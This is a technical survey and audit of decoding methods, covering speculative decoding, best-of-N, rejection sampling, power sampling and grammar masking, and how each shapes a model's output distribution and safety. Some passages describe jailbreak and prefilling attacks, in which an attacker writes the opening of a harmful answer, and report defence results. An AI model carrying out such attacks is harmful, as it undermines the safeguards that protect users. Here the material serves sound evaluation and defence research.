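Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether a badly aligned draft model can make the output less safe. The main experiment used 953 prompts covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness and general knowledge. Kadadekar ran them on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with three draft-target pairs of small Llama and Qwen models, and compared each pair with its target running alone.

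In the harshest test, Kadadekar trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama draft on human preference data with the labels swapped, so that it learned to prefer the worse of two replies. On its own, this reversed draft refused 2% of harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, compared with 93% for the ordinary draft. When Kadadekar paired each draft with the same 3-billion-parameter target, the outputs were byte-identical in all 4,006 cases.

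The target refused 79% of AdvBench requests, whether it ran alone or with either draft. So the ordinary draft, which refused more often than the target, didn't make the system safer, and the reversed draft didn't make it less safe.

The 4,006 matches are between outputs produced with one draft and outputs produced with the other. Fewer outputs matched those of the target running alone: 2,592 of 2,859 (90.66%). Kadadekar attributes the 267 differences to rounding, and only ten of them changed the safety classification. Identical output with two drafts could also mean that the server never loaded the second one. A replication should therefore compare acceptance rates, which ought to fall with the reversed draft.

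Kadadekar measures effects with Cohen's h, a scale for gaps between proportions on which 0.2 conventionally counts as small. The largest value for AdvBench refusals was 0.024, for a drop from 79% to 78%. It came from a rerun with a different number format, not from the test of the reversed draft. The same rerun produced the largest value on any safety measure, 0.054, when a jailbreak score moved from 40.8% to 43.5%. Kadadekar counts this as equivalent within a margin of three points, but also estimates that the smallest difference a single comparison could reliably detect is 7.4 to 8.3 points. The rerun is therefore weak evidence about number formats. The finding about drafts doesn't depend on the rerun, since identical outputs must get identical scores.

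The study covers only temperature zero, one version of one serving system, and two model families. A 70-billion-parameter target refused 83.9% of AdvBench requests with an 8-billion-parameter draft, but Kadadekar did not run that target alone, so the figure has no baseline. Kadadekar presents the byte-identical result as a check on the software, because the theory already predicts it.

The proof still holds above temperature zero, but outputs vary from run to run, so a byte-for-byte comparison can't show whether the two methods are equivalent. Chen and colleagues compared benchmark scores instead. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Chinchilla solved 47.0% with speculative sampling and 45.1% with plain sampling, a gap of three problems. On a summarisation benchmark, the scores were 0.114 and 0.112, respectively.

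### Rules that accept more of the draft

Some methods change the acceptance rule on purpose, usually for speed. Let b(x) be the probability of accepting a proposed token x, and r(x) the distribution that replacements come from. The method then samples from

b(x) · q(x) + R · r(x), where R = Σ (1 − b(u)) · q(u).

If this doesn't simplify to p(x), the draft generally affects the text. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) similarly describes every relaxed method that needs no training as choosing a substitute target distribution. Three common changes are easy to work out.

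After rejecting a draft token, a program can draw the replacement from the target distribution p instead of the residual, so that it doesn't have to store the draft model's full distribution q. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this shortcut is widely used. A token's output probability becomes min(p, q) + R · p, where R is the overall probability of rejection, which is at most twice the token's probability under p.

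**Lenience.** Leviathan and colleagues suggest multiplying q(x) by a number l below 1 before the acceptance test. No token's probability can then exceed p(x)/l.

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) describes interpolation rules, which produce a weighted average of the two models, (1 − w) · p + w · q.

The table applies these rules to the example above. Each cell gives the chance that the reply opens with "Sorry", followed by the share of proposals rejected.

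| Rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10%, 40% rejected | 10%, 70% rejected |
| Replacing from the target | 14%, 40% rejected | 17%, 70% rejected |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | 20%, 30% rejected | 20%, 60% rejected |
| Lenience, l = 0.2 | 50%, 0% rejected | 50%, 30% rejected |
| Interpolation, w = 0.25 | 20%, 30% rejected | 27.5%, 52.5% rejected |

With l = 0.2, the program accepts everything draft A proposes, so the method is equivalent to sampling from draft A, and the target's passes don't affect the output.

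The same leak can make a system less safe if the draft is the worse-aligned model. Lenience limits how much more likely a single token can become than under the target, but these limits multiply over a reply. At l = 0.5, a 20-token reply could in principle become about a million times more likely.

Yin and colleagues showed that, for rules that accept at least as often as the exact one, the rejection probability plus the smallest achievable distance from p always equals TV(p, q). Lowering the rejection probability therefore raises that smallest distance by the same amount. With draft A, lenience of 0.5 lowers the rejection probability from 0.4 to 0.3 and moves the output 0.1 away from the target. Drawing replacements from the target is worse, because it moves the output 0.16 away without reducing rejections.

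The loss may be acceptable in practice. *Hibana* (2026) accepts a token with probability min(1, eˢ · p(x)/q(x)), which is lenience with l = e⁻ˢ, but only for tokens that the target already ranks highly. With s = 0.5, it accepted 26 to 43% more tokens per pass, with no clear drop in accuracy. However, accuracy benchmarks might not detect a change in refusals.

Other rules accept tokens without comparing probabilities. *When, What, and How* (2025) describes Judge Decoding, which trains a small classifier on the target's internal representations to decide whether a proposed token is good enough. Here b(x) is whatever the classifier has learned, so an auditor has to measure the output distribution instead of deriving it.

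Many relaxed rules have a setting that restores exactness, such as s = 0 in *Hibana*, or α = 0 and β = 1 in the rule *VIA-SD* (2026) describes. It is a convenient control, because if a safety gain remains at that setting, the draft didn't cause it. Reward-shifted speculative sampling, which gets a full audit below, also changes the rule on purpose.

### Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding

Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, use a small safety-trained model both as the draft and as part of the target distribution. They wanted to defend against prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, to recover from such openings, and combined it with larger models. At each step the method scores a set of candidate tokens with

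(1 − w) · p(large) + w · p(small).

The method has two modes. In the utility mode, w is 0.3 for Llama 2 models, and the candidates are mostly tokens that both models rank highly. In the safety mode, w is 0.8 and the candidates are the top ten tokens of either model. After every seven tokens, the method checks how often the combined score chose the token that TinyLlama had proposed. A low match rate suggests an attack and turns on the safety mode. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has this comparison the wrong way round, so an auditor should see which version the released code follows.)

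The experiments used greedy decoding, so the method always outputs the candidate with the highest combined score and accepts a proposal only if it is that token. Speculation is exact with respect to the combined distribution, so running both models at every step without speculation would give the same text, apart from rounding differences. The match rate would also be the same, because it depends only on which tokens rank highest in the two distributions.

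In the safety mode, the combination is often equivalent to the small model alone. Suppose TinyLlama gives its top token a probability g. That token scores at least 0.8g, and any other token scores at most 0.8(1 − g) + 0.2. When g is above 0.625, TinyLlama's top token therefore has the highest score, regardless of the large model's probabilities. So for much of a refusal, the method is probably equivalent to greedy decoding from TinyLlama.

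With ten prefilled tokens, the defence cut the attack success rate on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 33.0% to 3.6%. Fine-tuning the large model itself cut it to 1.2%. On Vicuna, a less secure model, the defence cut the rate from 68.2% to 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for fine-tuning.

Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 32.3% to 26.5% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 81.8% to 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy much further, to 10.3%.

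These changes come from the combined distribution and the switch between modes. Speculation makes generation faster, with each token taking 0.71 to 0.92 times as long as in the undefended model. Wang and colleagues' tables don't include results for the fine-tuned TinyLlama on its own, which would show how much of the safety the large model adds. Another good baseline would be a simple router that sends suspicious requests to TinyLlama.

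### SafeSpec

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, check whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. The draft writes a step, and the target reads it once and produces two scores. One is a quality rating from 0 to 9, and the other comes from a small safety classifier attached to the target. What happens next depends on the scores:

- If the step is safe and gets a 9, the program keeps it.
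- If the step is safe but rated lower, the target writes its own.
- If the step looks unsafe, the program deletes it and inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary. The draft then writes 20 candidate steps, and the program keeps the one with the highest safety score.

The rule never compares p with q, so the draft does not cancel. Leaving aside a limit on retries, the probability of a step s is

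A(s) · q(s) + L · p(s) + U · m(s).

Here p and q are distributions over whole steps, and A(s) is 1 if s passes both checks and 0 otherwise. L is the chance that the draft model's step is safe but not good enough, U is the chance that it looks unsafe, and m is the distribution of the safest of 20 steps sampled from the draft model with the reminder in place. If every step passed both checks, the output would be the same as the draft model's.

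Xu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-32B with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model. The table gives the average success rate of seven jailbreak attacks, the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that were refused, and the speed on ordinary benchmarks.

| Method | Attacks succeeding | Harmless requests refused | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 65% | 1% | 1.00× |
| Exact speculative sampling | 65% | 1% | 1.38× |
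| Step-level acceptance, no safety check | 67% | 8% | 2.14× |
| SafeSpec without the reminder | 44% | 6% | |
| SafeSpec with one sample instead of 20 | 27% | 8% | |
| SafeSpec | 7% | 10% | 2.06× |
| Refusing whenever the classifier objects | 1% | 73% | |

The second row is consistent with the proof, since exact speculation barely changed the attack success rate. With a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate was 51% for the target alone and 50% with exact speculation.

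SafeSpec's protection comes from a classifier, an extra prompt with a safety reminder, and best-of-20 sampling, none of which requires a draft model. The reminder matters most, because removing it raises the attack success rate from 7% to 44%. A standing safety reminder in the prompt, with no second model or classifier, brought the target model's rate down to 31%. Running the classifier, the reminder and the 20 samples on the target model alone would show whether the draft model has any effect on safety.

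Exact speculation contributes a factor of 1.38 to SafeSpec's speedup and preserves the target's distribution. The rest of the speedup comes from keeping steps solely because the target rated them highly, which changes the distribution even on harmless questions. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions was 58% for the target alone, 55% with exact speculation and 52% with SafeSpec. Exact speculation shouldn't lower accuracy, so its three-point drop gives a rough idea of the noise in these scores. Under attack, SafeSpec rewrites steps so often that it runs at 0.87 times the speed of the target alone.

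## The distributions that rejection sampling and best-of-N produce

SafeSpec deletes steps that look unsafe and keeps the best of 20 replacements. Many simpler methods only discard replies until one passes a test, or only draw several replies and keep the best. In both cases, a short formula gives the output distribution and shows how much the judge or reward model can change it.

### Classical rejection sampling

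Rejection sampling turns samples from one distribution, q, into exact samples from another, p. It needs a number M such that p(y) ≤ M · q(y) for every reply y. The procedure draws y from q, accepts it with probability p(y)/(M · q(y)), and starts again after a rejection.

On any one attempt, the probability of drawing y and accepting it is

q(y) · p(y)/(M · q(y)) = p(y)/M.

Summing p(y)/M over all replies gives an overall acceptance probability of 1/M, so the procedure takes M draws on average to accept a reply. The distribution of accepted replies is p(y)/M divided by 1/M, which is p(y).

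In the earlier example with draft A, the largest ratio is 3, for "Sure" (60% under the target and 20% under the draft), so rejection sampling needs three draws on average. For whole replies the ratios multiply, so a ratio of 3 at each of 20 tokens would require an M of about 3.5 billion. This is why speculative sampling works token by token and replaces a rejected token with one drawn from the residual distribution.

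A common error is to use an M that is too small. An acceptance probability can't exceed 1, so the output distribution is then proportional to the smaller of p(y) and M · q(y). For instance, a program might apply the speculative acceptance rule but keep resampling from the draft until it accepts a sample, which amounts to setting M to 1. With draft A, it would produce "Sure", "Here" and "Sorry" 33%, 50% and 17% of the time, instead of the target's 60%, 30% and 10%.

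### Resampling until a judge accepts

Suppose a program draws replies from a model and shows each one to a judge, which accepts reply y with probability a(y). The program returns the first reply that passes. Its output distribution is

p(y) · a(y) / w, where w = Σ p(u) · a(u).

This is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance, and the average number of draws is 1/w. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* for a judge that accepts every reply whose reward reaches a threshold.

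If 70% of a model's replies are good, and the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones, then w, the share of all replies accepted, is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Good replies make up 0.63/0.69, or 91%, of the output. The table compares this with other cases.

| Good replies from the model | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Good replies in the output | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
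| 70% | 90% | 20% | 91% | 1.45 |
| 70% | 45% | 10% | 91% | 2.9 |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% | 2 |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% | 4.3 |

The judge multiplies the odds of a good reply by the ratio of its acceptance rate for good replies to its acceptance rate for bad ones, which is 4.5 in the first row. A stricter judge with the same ratio needs more draws without changing the odds further, and a judge that accepts good and bad replies at the same rate has no effect on the odds. The last row matters for safety because the same judge still leaves 81% of the output bad on a prompt where the model nearly always gives bad replies.

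An auditor should therefore ask for the two acceptance rates separately. Overall accuracy can mislead, since a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time on the first model even though it doesn't change the model's output distribution.

Real programs also stop after a fixed number of attempts. If the program returns the third draw whether or not it would be accepted, the share of good replies falls from 91% to 89% in the first row and from 19% to 11% in the last row.

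### The tilted distribution

A judge that gives scores allows finer control than one that only accepts or rejects. As in alignment training, the usual objective is to find the distribution π that maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖p),

where the expectation is over replies from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/p(y)), which measures how far π has moved from the original model p. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

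To find the optimum, write the objective as a single sum and move the reward inside the logarithm:

−β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because it adds up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing it by Z gives the tilted distribution

p\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π‖p\*). The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is at its best when the divergence is zero, so the unique optimum is π = p\*.

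As before, a constant reward cancels. If the reward is 1 for passing replies and 0 for others, p\* approaches the model's distribution conditioned on the reply passing as β goes to zero.

Rejection sampling can also produce p\* exactly. It draws replies from p and accepts each reply y with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward. When β is small and high rewards are rare, this takes an impractical number of draws.

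### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N replies from p and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N draws score no higher than y, which has probability F(y)^N. Subtracting the probability that all N score strictly lower gives the chance that y wins:

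F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

The formula assumes that no two replies have the same reward. In an example from Beirami and colleagues, the model gives the worst of three possible replies 30% of the time, the middle one 60% and the best one 10%. The table shows the replies' probabilities under best-of-4 and under a tilted distribution chosen to give the best reply the same probability as best-of-4 does.

| | Worst | Middle | Best |
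|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.8% | 64.8% | 34.4% |
| Tilted, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.78 | 8.0% | 57.6% | 34.4% |

The worst reply is ten times as likely under the tilted distribution as under best-of-N. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the rewards, while tilting depends on their sizes, so the two generally differ. They are exactly equivalent when the reward takes only two values, pass and fail, and the program breaks ties at random. Both then shift probability from failing to passing replies without changing the relative probabilities within each group. But the β that matches a given N depends on how often the model's replies pass, so it varies from prompt to prompt.

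Best-of-N often performs about as well as the optimal distribution. Beirami and colleagues found that, for a given divergence from the original model, best-of-N beats plain sampling almost as often as the optimal distribution does.

#### How far best-of-N moves the model

Many papers gave the divergence between best-of-N and the original model as exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound.

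We can derive the formula by lining up the replies from worst to best along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability. Drawing a reply is then the same as drawing a uniform random number. The largest of N such numbers has density N · u^(N−1), and its divergence from the uniform distribution is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Converting the number back into a reply discards information, which cannot increase the divergence.

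In the three-reply example with N = 4, the bound is 0.64 and the true divergence is 0.45. With two equally likely replies, the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit as N increases. The bound is nearly exact when every reply is very improbable, as with long texts, but it can be far too high for a question like "What is the capital of France?"

A simpler bound is often more useful in an audit. If a share b of the model's replies are harmful, all N draws are harmful with probability b^N, and then no reward model can select a harmless one. For example, if 90% of replies to a jailbreak are harmful, best-of-4 leaves at least 66% harmful. The largest possible reduction is b − b^N, which is at most 25 percentage points for N = 2 and 47 for N = 4. If a paper reports a larger reduction, its method must have changed something besides which of the N replies is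 selected.

#### When the reward carries no information

If the reward is random noise, drawn afresh for each candidate, best-of-N chooses among the N candidates without regard to their text. Its output then has exactly the same distribution as plain sampling, but takes N times the compute to generate. The same is true if all replies get the same reward and best-of-N breaks ties at random. In both cases the KL divergence from plain sampling is zero, although the formula log N − (N − 1)/N gives 1.84 for N = 16.

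A reward unrelated to quality can still change the text. If a reward model mostly measures length, best-of-N produces longer replies that may be no better.

### Soft best-of-N

Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, propose a version that doesn't always keep the winner. It draws N replies and then picks one at random with weights exp(r(y)/β). Several other methods are limits of this one:

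- As β goes to zero, it becomes best-of-N.
- As β goes to infinity, or if N = 1, it is plain sampling.
- With β fixed and N going to infinity, it becomes the tilted distribution.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence of soft best-of-N from the tilted distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2β))/N. With β = 1 and N = 16, this bound is 0.017, so the two distributions are almost the same. With β = 0.1 and the same N, the bound is 344, which is too large to guarantee anything. Verdun and colleagues also show that the error can't in general shrink faster than 1/N. If a method is said to sample from the tilted distribution, its values of N and β therefore need to be checked together.

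### Guided Speculative Inference

Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, use a small draft model to speed up soft best-of-N from a large target model. Writing p for the target and q for the draft, the method generates one reasoning step at a time:

1. The draft writes N candidate steps.
2. A reward model scores each one, and the program adjusts the score to r + β · log(p/q), which corrects for the difference between the models.
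3. The program picks a candidate with weights exp(r/β) · p/q.
4. If the adjusted score of the chosen step is at least 0.5, the program keeps it. Otherwise the target writes N candidates of its own, and the program picks one by ordinary soft best-of-N.

The correction cancels the draft's effect on the output distribution only as N grows. With N = 1 there is only one candidate, so without the threshold in step 4 the method would be equivalent to sampling from the draft.

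The main theorem gives a number of candidates that guarantees a divergence of at most ε from the target's tilted distribution:

N ≥ ((χ² + 1) · exp(2R/β) − 1) / (exp(ε) − 1).

Here R is the largest reward, and χ² measures how poorly the draft model covers the target model's distribution, with zero meaning the two are identical. The experiments drew at most 256 candidates. They used rewards up to 1 and a setting equivalent to β = 0.05, so exp(2R/β) is e⁴⁰, about 2 × 10¹⁷.

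The published theorem doesn't guarantee a good approximation at the settings used in the experiments, but the approximation may still be good because the bound is very loose. The proof replaces the average of exp(r/β) under the target with 1, its smallest possible value. If a step drawn from the target has reward 1 a tenth of the time, using the true average would reduce e⁴⁰ to at most 100.

The theorem also leaves out the threshold. Even with unlimited candidates, the full method wouldn't sample from the tilted distribution, because it outputs a step below the threshold only when two draws in a row fall below it. If such steps make up 10% of the tilted distribution, they make up 1% of the output. A second theorem covers the full method and shows, under further assumptions, that the method's expected reward falls short of the tilted distribution's by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N.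 This bound doesn't guarantee that the output distribution is close to the tilted one.

In tests on mathematics and science questions, the method had up to 28% lower latency than soft best-of-N from the target. With the Qwen3 models and 16 candidates, it kept 91.5% of the draft's choices and lost about 3% of the target's accuracy in relative terms. Removing the threshold lowered accuracy, though less at large N, as expected if the draft's influence fades with more candidates. Geuter and colleagues found that the full method beat soft best-of-N from the target in some settings. This may be because the threshold gives low-scoring steps a second chance.

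An exact alternative would be to generate each of the target's N candidates by speculative sampling. Geuter and colleagues left this out because the method loses its speed advantage in large batches.

Both theorems concern a single reasoning step. Tilting every step doesn't tilt the whole solution, for a reason that also affects many other methods.

### Reweighting tokens and reweighting whole replies

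The most common mistake in this area is to treat reweighting each token as equivalent to reweighting whole replies. The two gave different results in the Yes/No example, and a simpler case shows why. Suppose a reply starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. A has one possible continuation and B has two equally likely ones, so the three complete replies have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

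Squaring the probabilities of whole replies and renormalising gives the reply that starts with A a probability of 67%. Doing the same token by token leaves it at 50%, because A and B are equally likely at the first step.

The two distributions differ because they are normalised differently, and *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. The token-level method divides by a new total at every step, so the probability of a whole reply is its original probability raised to the chosen power, then divided by the product of those totals. The distributions agree only if this product is the same for every reply. In the example, the product is 0.5 for the reply that starts with A and 0.25 for the others.

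There is a general rule for doing the reweighting correctly. Suppose each whole reply should have probability proportional to p(y) · W(y), for some weight W. Adding up over all continuations shows that the next token v must have probability proportional to

p(v) · (the average of W over the ways the model might continue after v).

The second factor is a lookahead factor. It takes a different form for each method:

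| Goal | Weight W on the whole reply | Lookahead factor for a token |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a judge | a(y) | The chance that the finished reply will pass |
| Tilting by a reward | exp(r(y)/β) | The average of exp(r/β) over continuations |
| Raising to the power α | p(y)^(α−1) | p(v)^(α−1) times the sum of p(continuation)^α |
| Obeying a grammar | 1 if valid, 0 if not | The chance that the finished reply will be valid |

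Token-level shortcuts drop the average over continuations or replace it with something that takes less compute. They are exact when the omitted part is the same for every candidate token. For example, Verdun and colleagues show that tilting tokens is equivalent to tilting whole sequences if the tokens are independent and the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. A language model's tokens aren't independent, so this rarely applies. Token-level and whole-reply methods also agree on the last token, and therefore on any benchmark where the answer is a single token.

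### Power sampling and low temperature

Power sampling draws whole replies with probability proportional to p(y)^α, usually with α = 4. It is a special case of tilting in which the reward is β(α − 1) · log p(y), so it uses the model's own confidence instead of a reward model. It is not equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/α. Karan and Du (2025) prove this in *Reasoning with Sampling* and call the belief that the two are equivalent a common misconception.

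Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, illustrate the difference with a model that answers "what is 2 + 2?" It guesses 60% of the time and is then right 55% of the time. Otherwise it plans its answer and is right 95% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25 the model plans only 16.5% of the time, because guessing is the more likely first step. Power sampling with α = 4 raises planning to 55%. The overall accuracy is 71% for plain sampling, 74% at the low temperature and 86% for power sampling. (Greedy decoding gets 100%, since it guesses and then gives the more likely answer, which happens to be correct. Toy examples can prove that two distributions differ, but not that one is better.)

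#### How much the difference matters

Nobody can compute p(y)^α for every possible reply, so practical methods approximate the distribution. Karan and Du repeatedly pick a random position in the text, regenerate everything after it at the low temperature, and accept or reject the new version using a rule that would give the right distribution after enough repetitions. This generates almost nine times as many tokens as plain sampling.

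On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6% to 74.8%. Lowering the temperature alone raised it to 69.0%, achieving 77% of that gain. For the other two models, it achieved 63% and 72% of the gain. Lowering the temperature takes no extra compute and accounts for most of the improvement, though the two methods aren't equivalent.

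Later methods are faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the lookahead factor by generating several short continuations of each candidate. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) generates many replies in parallel at the low temperature and gives each a weight exactly equal to the product of totals by which the two distributions differ. It periodically copies replies with high weights and drops those with low weights. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses a similar method with a draft model and reports a 10% gain in accuracy over the target model.

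*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) tested whether these programs sample from the power distribution. In Power-SMC with 64 parallel replies, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight replies effectively counted. By the end, all the replies descended from six distinct openings. The likelihood of the output also hardly changed with α, though it should rise as α rises.

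They then tried simpler methods that only search for likely text. One draws 16 replies at the low temperature and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Another, best-of-N with resampling, keeps the four most likely partial replies every 64 tokens and duplicates them. They also used Power-RLOO to train models directly to match the power distribution. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

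| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best-of-16 by average log-probability | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Power-RLOO | Collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

On these problems, best-of-N with resampling scored within a point of Power-SMC for all three models. This is good evidence that Power-SMC's gains come from selecting likely text, and that its weights add little. The evidence is weaker on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where best-of-N with resampling scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC. Ordinary best-of-16 scored less than one point above Power-SMC there.

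The last row suggests that the power distribution may be the wrong target. Short replies tend to have higher probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. When Talwar and colleagues trained the base Qwen model to match the power distribution more closely, it collapsed into very short replies. The approximate samplers avoid this problem because they match the distribution less accurately. On the instruction-tuned Qwen model, however, the closer match gave the best results of any method, including 41.0% on GPQA compared with 35.8% for Power-SMC.

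### Grammar constraints under speculative decoding

Many applications need output in a strict format, such as JSON. The usual method is masking, where the program removes every token that would break the format at each step and renormalises the probabilities of the rest. Many systems combine this with speculative sampling.

Exact verification preserves whichever distribution the program supplies as the target, which here is the masked one. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that the result differs from what users might expect, which is the model's own distribution conditioned on valid output. The two differ because masking treats all permitted tokens as equally likely to lead to a valid ending.

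For example, suppose a model starts with A or B equally often. Everything it writes after A is valid, but only 1% of what it writes after B is. Masking still starts with B half the time and then forces the text into a valid form. Conditioning on validity starts with B only 1% of the time. Resampling until the output is valid produces that conditional distribution, and here it takes about two draws on average.

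Resampling isn't always practical. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on strings of 16 balanced parentheses, which the model produces unaided about once in ten million attempts. The total variation distance between the masked and conditioned distributions was 0.996, so they barely overlap. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Across 33 combinations of models and grammars, the actual output was always within 0.007 of the masked distribution, as the proof predicts.

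Masking is exact if every permitted token has the same chance of leading to a valid ending. Otherwise the program has to multiply each token's probability by that chance, which is the lookahead factor in the table above. Using the exact factor reduced the distances for the JSON formats to zero, up to rounding. Computing that factor is intractable for grammars in general, and a quick estimate that looks one token ahead made some JSON results worse.

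The same applies to a list of banned words. Masking them at each step guarantees that they won't appear, but it can produce sentences with openings that the model rarely uses when it avoids those words without masking.

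## A worked audit of reward-shifted speculative sampling

Under exact verification, aligning only the draft model has no effect on the text. Reward-shifted speculative sampling (SSS) changes the verification rule so that an aligned draft does have an effect. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) states that the new rule "recovers the RLHF optimal solution". RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common form of alignment training, and its optimal solution is the tilted distribution from the previous section.

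Li and colleagues presented the method in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The details below follow the third version of their preprint. The derivations and the interpretations of the paper's tables are this audit's own.

### The rule and the theorem

SSS uses three next-token distributions:

- p comes from the target, a large model without preference training.
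- s comes from the SFT draft, a small model after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies in a preference dataset.
- d comes from the aligned draft, which is the SFT draft after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

The aligned draft makes the proposals, and the program accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/s(x)). At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from

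max(0, d(x) · (p(x)/s(x) − 1)),

rescaled to add up to 1. If it accepts every proposal, it starts the next round without drawing an extra token from the target.

The proposals come from d, but the acceptance test compares p with s. The reasoning is that preference training multiplies the small model's probabilities by a reward weight, w = exp(r/β). Multiplying d by p/s should then replace the small model's probabilities with the target's and keep the reward weight.

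SSS has to run three models, although Li and colleagues describe it as using only a draft and a target model. The third is the small SFT draft, whose probabilities the acceptance test also needs.

According to the theorem, if d(y) = s(y) · w(y) for every reply y, then SSS samples replies exactly from the RLHF optimum π\*, where π\*(y) is proportional to p(y) · w(y).

### The gap in the proof

The proof covers a single token. If d = s · w and π\* = p · w, then p/s equals π\*/d. The acceptance test is therefore the standard speculative sampling test with d as the draft and π\* as the target, so the standard exactness proof applies.

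The problem is the equation π\* = p · w. In the main text, the optimum π\* is only proportional to p · w, whose values generally don't add up to 1. The appendix replaces the proportionality sign with an equals sign, and the proof then uses the fact that the probabilities in π\* add up to 1.

Keeping the constants shows what goes wrong. Let Z(s) be the sum of s · w over all tokens, and Z(p) the sum of p · w. The correct formulas are d = s · w/Z(s) and π\* = p · w/Z(p). Adding a constant to the reward can make Z(s) equal to 1, as the theorem assumes. But the same constant applies to the target, and nothing makes Z(p) equal to 1 as well. With c = Z(p)/Z(s), the quantity that the rule really works with is

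d · p/s = c · π\*.

If R is the probability of a rejection, the output distribution is

min(d, c · π\*) + R · max(0, c · π\* − d)/(R + c − 1).

In the standard proof, R cancels the number that rescales the residual distribution. Here that number is R + c − 1, so the two cancel only if c = 1.

The method gives any token that is less likely under the target than under the SFT draft exactly c times its optimal probability. Since both distributions sum to 1, such a token always exists unless they are identical. So the single-token result holds only when c = 1, meaning the average reward weight is the same under the target and the SFT draft.

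### A counterexample

Suppose there are two tokens. The SFT draft gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward weights are 3 and 1, and the target's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

The aligned draft is proportional to (1.5, 0.5), which gives probabilities of 75% and 25%. The optimum is proportional to (0.6, 0.8), which gives about 43% and 57%. The normalizing constants are Z(s) = 2 and Z(p) = 1.4, so c = 1.4/2 = 0.7.

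The program accepts the first token with probability p/s = 0.4, so that token reaches the output with probability 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30. The program always accepts the second token, which contributes 0.25. The remaining 0.45 is the probability of a rejection, and every replacement is the second token because the residual is zero for the first. The output is therefore the first token 30% of the time and the second 70%.

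| Rule, with the aligned draft proposing | First token | Second token | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard speculative sampling | 20% | 80% | 55% |
| SSS | 30% | 70% | 45% |
| SSS with c included (see below) | 43% | 57% | 32% |
| RLHF optimum | 43% | 57% | |

In this example, SSS moves the output towards the higher-reward token, but less than halfway from the target to the optimum. The error can be smaller. If the target's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 instead, c is 1.3, and SSS gives the first token a probability of 90%, compared with 92% at the optimum.

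One counterexample disproves the theorem as stated, but it doesn't show how large the error is for real models. That depends on how far c is from 1. c is easy to measure because it equals the sum of d · p/s over the vocabulary, and a program running SSS already has all three distributions. Logging c at every step would take a few lines of code.

### The corrected rule is proxy tuning

The repair is to divide by c. The program should accept a token with probability min(1, p/(c · s)) and draw replacements from max(0, d · (p/(c · s) − 1)), rescaled. This is exact speculative sampling with d as the draft and d · p/(c · s) as the target. In logits, that target is

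z(target) + z(aligned draft) − z(SFT draft).

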